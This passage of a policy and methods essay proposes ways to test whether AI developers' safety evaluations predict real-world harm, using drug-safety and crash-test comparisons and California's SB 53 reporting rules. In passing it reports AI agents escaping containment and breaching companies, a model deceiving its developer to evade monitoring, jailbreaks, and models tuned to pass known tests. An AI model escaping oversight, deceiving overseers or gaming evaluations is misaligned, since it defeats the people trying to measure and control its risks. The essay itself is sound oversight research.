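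If a card doesn't mention a risk, the coders should enter "no forecast" instead of guessing. The study can then report coverage separately, as the share of later problems for which the developer had published any relevant test. OpenAI's lack of a published test for flattery in April 2025 would lower its coverage but not its accuracy.

### Choosing the outcome and the window

Someone without access to company records could adapt the drug study's approach and count a safety event whenever a developer withdraws a model, restricts it because of a fault found in use, or publishes a warning about such a fault. These events are public and dated, but they reflect how people reacted, which may differ from how much harm occurred. Fable 5's suspension would count as an event, although the jailbreak behind it may have been trivial. An honest developer would also have more recorded events than a secretive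 one. The drug researchers largely avoided this problem because a regulator issued the warnings.

The definition of an event can change the result. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69.2%), more than twice the share in the broader drug study. But this count includes ordinary new warnings and precautions, which affected 33 of the drugs. Six had a new boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two were withdrawn. Even if these were all different drugs, only 12 of the 52 (23%) would have had the kind of event that Downing and colleagues counted. The researcher should therefore set a strict and a broad definition before looking at any outcomes, and publish results for both.

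The length of follow-up matters as much. In the drug study, the median time to a first event was 4.2 years, and three-quarters of first events came after 2.5 years. Researchers who had stopped following each drug at 2.5 years would have found problems with about 18 drugs (8%) instead of 71 (32%).

AI developers replace models far more quickly, so a window of several years would be useless for most models. Millions of people can use a model in the first 90 days after general release, which makes that period long enough for a first count. A second count at one year would include harms that develop more slowly, such as emotional dependence. If a developer withdraws a model early, the researcher should count only the time it was available. For example, Fable 5 was in use for only a few days before its suspension, so it shouldn't be recorded as going 90 days without a serious jailbreak.

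### Scoring direction, ranking and calibration

The easiest forecast to score is whether a fault will become more or less common. The researcher counts how often the change went in the direction the card had implied. Small changes may be noise, so it is sensible to set a minimum size of change in advance, as OpenAI did with its factor of 1.5.

The researcher can measure how well tests rank models by taking every pair of models tested for the same risk and counting how often the one with the worse test result also had the worse outcome. Chance alone would give 50% on average. A developer's tests have a one-in-six chance of ranking three releases perfectly by luck, and a one-in-120 chance of ranking five. Comparing models from different developers would provide more pairs, but only if the developers ran the same test in the same way.

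Checking calibration means comparing the predicted probabilities with how often trouble occurred. If cards imply a 5% chance of serious trouble in each of 40 rows, about two rows should have trouble. If six do, the forecasts were probably too optimistic. With a true chance of 5% and independent rows, six or more would have trouble only about 1.4% of the time.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose that 10 of 100 releases cause harm. Someone who says "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a developer which releases to worry about. Someone else says 30% for 20 releases, of which six cause harm, and 5% for the other 80, of which four do. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for harm, 0 for none), is 0.09 for the first person and 0.08 for the second. Lower is better, so the second person scores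 better by separating riskier releases from safer ones, though the difference is small because harm is uncommon in both groups.

Each score needs a baseline for comparison. One option is last year's rate for the same fault, which was hard for OpenAI's simulation to improve on. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests using forecasts from a control group that knows only basic facts about a model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If a developer with months of test results can't forecast better than such a group, its tests are adding little.

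### When safeguards hide a good forecast

A developer that takes a bad test result seriously will add safeguards, and if they work, the predicted harm won't happen. Suppose testers flag 20 of 100 releases as dangerous. Without further safeguards, half of the flagged releases and 10% of the rest would do serious harm. The developers then add safeguards that cut the rate for flagged releases to 10%, the same as for the rest.

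| | Flagged releases (20) | Other releases (80) | All harmful releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without added safeguards | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 18 |
| With safeguards on flagged releases | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 10 |

The test picked out releases that were five times as dangerous as the others, and acting on its results prevented eight of the 18 harms. But the researcher sees only the bottom row, where flagged and unflagged releases did harm equally often, so the test seems to have no predictive validity. With slightly better safeguards, only one flagged release in 20 would do harm, and flagged releases would seem safer than unflagged ones.

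A researcher who knows how well the safeguards work can estimate how often releases would have done damage without them. If the safeguards stop 80% of the harm and 10% of the protected releases still do damage, the rate without them would have been 0.10/(1 − 0.80) = 50%. But this estimate is sensitive to the 80% figure, and would fall to 25% if the safeguards stop only 60% of the harm.

To make such estimates, researchers need test results from both before and after mitigation (steps taken to lower a risk). *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found in early 2025 that few developers published both. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, but not for versions with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Many older cards will therefore be hard to use.

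In the same article, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on a set of chemistry questions related to weapons. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A forecast of misuse based only on the first result would have been the same for both models. That result also only approximates what the models could do without safeguards, because the researchers didn't have unprotected versions and instead chose questions harmless enough to get past the filters.

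### One model under different safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, make a poor natural experiment because Anthropic vets the users of Mythos. If those users carried out fewer attacks than Fable's users, the difference would mostly reflect Anthropic's choice of customers.

Anthropic could compare the two versions more fairly by replaying recorded attempts at misuse through both in a closed test and counting how many succeed. That would estimate the safeguards' effect without exposing anyone to harm, but it would probably overstate the protection because real attackers would change their methods after being blocked. The company could also compare faults that have little to do with a user's motives, such as deleting the wrong files during routine programming.

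A staged roll-out is better still if the developer chooses the first users at random. Some people have the new model for a few weeks while others keep the old one, so news events and changes in how people use AI affect both groups alike. OpenAI ran this kind of A/B test on the flattering version of GPT-4o and could have used it to count sycophantic replies.

Comparing how often a rare fault occurs requires large groups of replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe help with self-harm (3.7 per 100,000 replies), a developer would have to grade about 640,000 replies from each group. A service with hundreds of millions of users could easily supply that many replies, and most of the effort would go into grading them.

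Random assignment can also test some safeguards directly. OpenAI could give half of Codex's new customers a sandbox by default and let the other half choose whether to use one, then compare how many in each group lose files. Nobody could justify randomly removing protections against biological weapons, so researchers will have to rely on closed tests for the most serious risks.

### Models that nobody released

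Even if developers added no safeguards, a study of released models would understate how well tests predict harm. Developers hold back models that look dangerous, so the researcher sees outcomes only for models with fairly good results. Psychologists call this problem range restriction. Employers face it when they compare hiring test scores with job performance, because they never see how the applicants who failed would have done the job.

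If developers chose only by test score, a standard formula corrects for it. Let *r* be the correlation between scores and outcomes among released models, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among all models divided by that among released ones. The corrected correlation is

*r*·*u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.3 and *u* = 2, this gives 0.6/√1.27 = 0.53. A test that looked weak turns out to be moderately good.

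The correction assumes that outcomes change with scores in a straight line and vary around that line by the same amount at every score. It would be wrong if, for example, danger rose suddenly once a model could complete a whole attack unaided, as Claude Mythos Preview first did on one of AISI's ranges. The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 30 released models, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.60. After correction, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.83, so the test could be anywhere from useless to excellent.

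A researcher would need about 85 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. If developers released models regardless of their scores, the full correlation of 0.53 would be visible and 26 releases would be enough. Developers shouldn't do that, so a better solution is for them to publish scores for the versions they held back. Researchers could then calculate *u* instead of guessing it.

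Publishing every score would also reveal a bias in the other direction. If a developer tests version after version until one passes, that version may have passed partly by luck. If a version that is too dangerous to release has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is 65%.

SB 53 gives the state some information on models that the public never sees. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Cal OES's submission page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, says that companies submit these summaries confidentially. The state could therefore learn something about *u* from them, but an academic could not.

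### Counting uses as well as incidents

Suppose one model has 50 recorded incidents in a billion conversations and another has 20 in 100 million. The first has five incidents per 100 million conversations and the second has 20, so the second model's rate is four times as high even though it has fewer incidents. Allowing for chance, the true ratio is probably between about 2.4 and 6.7, if people were equally likely to notice and report an incident with either model.

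The number of conversations is a poor measure of exposure for some risks. An agent that works for two days has many more chances to break a rule than a chatbot that answers one question, so it would be fairer to count hours of work or actions taken. For suicide, a better measure may be the number of people in crisis who use the model. Developers seldom publish any of these figures for a particular model, so an outsider would often have to use the company's total number of users and give a wide range of estimates.

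### How crash researchers handled exposure

Car safety researchers found a way to compare risks without knowing how far anyone had driven. Euro NCAP crash-tests new cars in a laboratory and gives them star ratings. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, checked those ratings against Swedish police reports from 1994 to 2000. They used only collisions between two cars, so that both drivers were in the same crash, and compared the drivers' injuries.

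For cars with three stars, the police recorded 68 crashes in which both drivers were severely or fatally injured, 59 in which only the driver of the rated car was, and 140 in which only the other driver was. The relative risk is the number of injured drivers in the rated cars divided by the number in the other cars, or (68 + 59)/(68 + 140) = 0.61. For two-star cars it was 0.92. A heavier car protects its own driver and endangers the other, so the researchers adjusted for weight, which changed the relative risk to 0.68 for three-star cars and 0.91 for two-star cars. Overall, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

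*Developments in car crash safety* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with 202,360 Swedish two-car crashes. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 40% lower. Laboratory tests can therefore predict real harm quite well, at least for a hazard as common and well understood as a car crash.

The earlier study also found limits that an AI study should look for. Star ratings made no significant difference to minor injuries. Four-star cars did no better than three-star cars, though the analysis of severe injuries included only 59 crashes involving a four-star car. Lie and Tingvall warned that the ratings might not hold for an individual car model, and that the overall pattern did not prove the ratings were predictive. Manufacturers who care about safety tend to do well in tests, so a high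 rating might partly reflect that care. A car designed only to pass the test might still do badly on the road.

Comparing releases from the same developer would remove some of the difference between careful and careless companies. A developer could also train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in use. Newer tests that the developer hadn't seen would help detect such models.

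The car researchers Lie and Tingvall thought it important to find out whether cars with better Euro NCAP scores injured fewer people, even though the scores were meant to show how far a manufacturer had applied best practice, not to predict the result of a particular crash. The argument that AI tests only set lower bounds or find faults similarly gives the tests a purpose other than prediction.

A paired comparison could work for coding agents. Suppose a thousand companies each use both agents A and B for similar work. In three companies both agents delete important files, in 30 only A does, and in 12 only B does. The same formula gives (3 + 30)/(3 + 12) = 2.2, so A is about twice as likely to cause a loss. But while two cars are always in the same crash, a company might give A the harder jobs, which would make A look worse than it is.

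### Writing forecasts down before release

A retrospective study has to guess what developers expected, but for future releases, developers could state their expectations in advance. Chan proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a developer runs one set of tests and then predicts the results of another set that it hasn't been able to run. A regulator could build the second set with more varied inputs, keep the developer from using the model while making its predictions, and then compare the predictions with the results. Predictions that were about 50% accurate on yes-or-no questions would show that the developer didn't understand how its results carried over to new conditions.

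This checks one test against another and can finish before release. Checking forecasts against real use also requires filing them publicly, as OpenAI did with its predictions for GPT-5.4. A useful filing would give the row's model, deployment and risk, then a probability or rate, the counting method and the closing date. It should also list the safeguards the developer plans to use and give a second forecast for the model without them. A researcher would then know which forecast to use if the developer later changed the safeguards.

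Chan points out that underestimating what a model can do may lead to a dangerous release, while overestimating it mostly causes delay. If a regulator punishes only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests also grading developers' reasoning, or looking for consistent exaggeration over several forecasts. The Brier score already discourages some exaggeration. If the true chance of an incident is 5%, a developer that says so can expect a score of 0.0475, while one that says 30% to be safe can expect a worse score of 0.11.

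Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle. If a company publishes "a 3% chance that this model contributes to a death", a plaintiff could use that forecast against it. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest, reasonable forecast that proves wrong should therefore not break that rule, though it could still appear in other litigation. Developers might be more willing to deposit sealed forecasts with an independent body, which would open them on the closing date and publish only the scores.

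Chan is unsure that predictions are worth making. One objection is that a developer in doubt could run more tests instead. This objection is weaker for forecasts of real use, because extra tests can't show how closely test results match what happens in use. The other objection is that there is little point in scoring forecasters individually if all forecasters predict equally badly. That finding would still be valuable to regulators, who could stop treating a good test result as reassurance.

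### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is free and public and covers many developers, so it is useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody tested for. It is much less useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that contributions to such databases are voluntary and draw mostly on public information, which seldom includes an agent's reasoning or a log of its actions. Without those, a researcher may be unable to tell whether a safeguard failed, the user gave unclear instructions or the model ignored clear ones, and therefore which test the incident counts against.

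The OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically, and AI writes its summaries. It labels events as incidents if they led to harm, such as injury or damage to property, and as hazards if they could plausibly lead to an incident. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* shows how unreliable these labels can be. The summary describes unauthorised access and breaches at companies including Hugging Face and Modal, but the explanation below it classes the events as a hazard, on the grounds that there was no sign of actual harm. A researcher who counted incidents by label would miss this attack, even though it led to a lawsuit. It would be safer to use the monitor to find articles and have two people read them and classify the events.

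Neither database can supply a rate.

### Developers' logs

Developers' logs contain the failures and the total use, both of which the calculation needs, along with the model version and the safeguards in force. They are the only source that could supply the outcome for most rows on misbehaviour. But a log ends with the conversation, so it can't show whether a user followed bad medical advice. The evidence from logs also depends on what the company looks for, as the threat reports on Claude illustrate, and on how long it keeps the data.

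An independent researcher could work inside the company and publish only totals, which would protect users' privacy. Developers would have to keep more records to make this possible. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can request them later. For the study proposed here, the most important additions would be the number of sessions for each version and a dated record of changes to safeguards.

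### Reports that the law requires

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

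Grok's sexualised images and GPT-4o's flattery would not meet that definition. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet it either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these events triggered the law. A researcher relying on compulsory reports would have missed all of these cases.

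In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that poor safeguards had led to the attack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The law had not required OpenAI to report the attack, even though it was serious enough for a lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment would make such attacks reportable, but companies would still not have to report flattery, deepfakes or most file deletions.

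Researchers will also have trouble using the reports that do arrive. The law requires the reporting form to ask for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The form does not have to ask how many people used the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymous and aggregated, so nobody outside government will be able to match an incident with a system card.

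AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed by New York and Illinois, which also include incident reporting. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Because it is not yet in force, it has produced no data for a study of past releases. A shorter deadline will bring earlier reports, but developers will know less about the cause when they file them.

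The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for an account of the "chain of events" and a root cause analysis. These would help a researcher much more than California's short description, but the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to use. The reports go to officials, so outsiders would again need permission to see them.

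Officials could run part of the study themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that a main purpose of the law is to generate evidence about AI risks, and that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The Office of Emergency Services could privately match the confidential reports it will have with the public system cards, then publish how often the forecasts were right. The law lists what the reporting form must include and does not appear to forbid further questions, so the office could start by asking for the model's version, the safeguards in force and the number of sessions.
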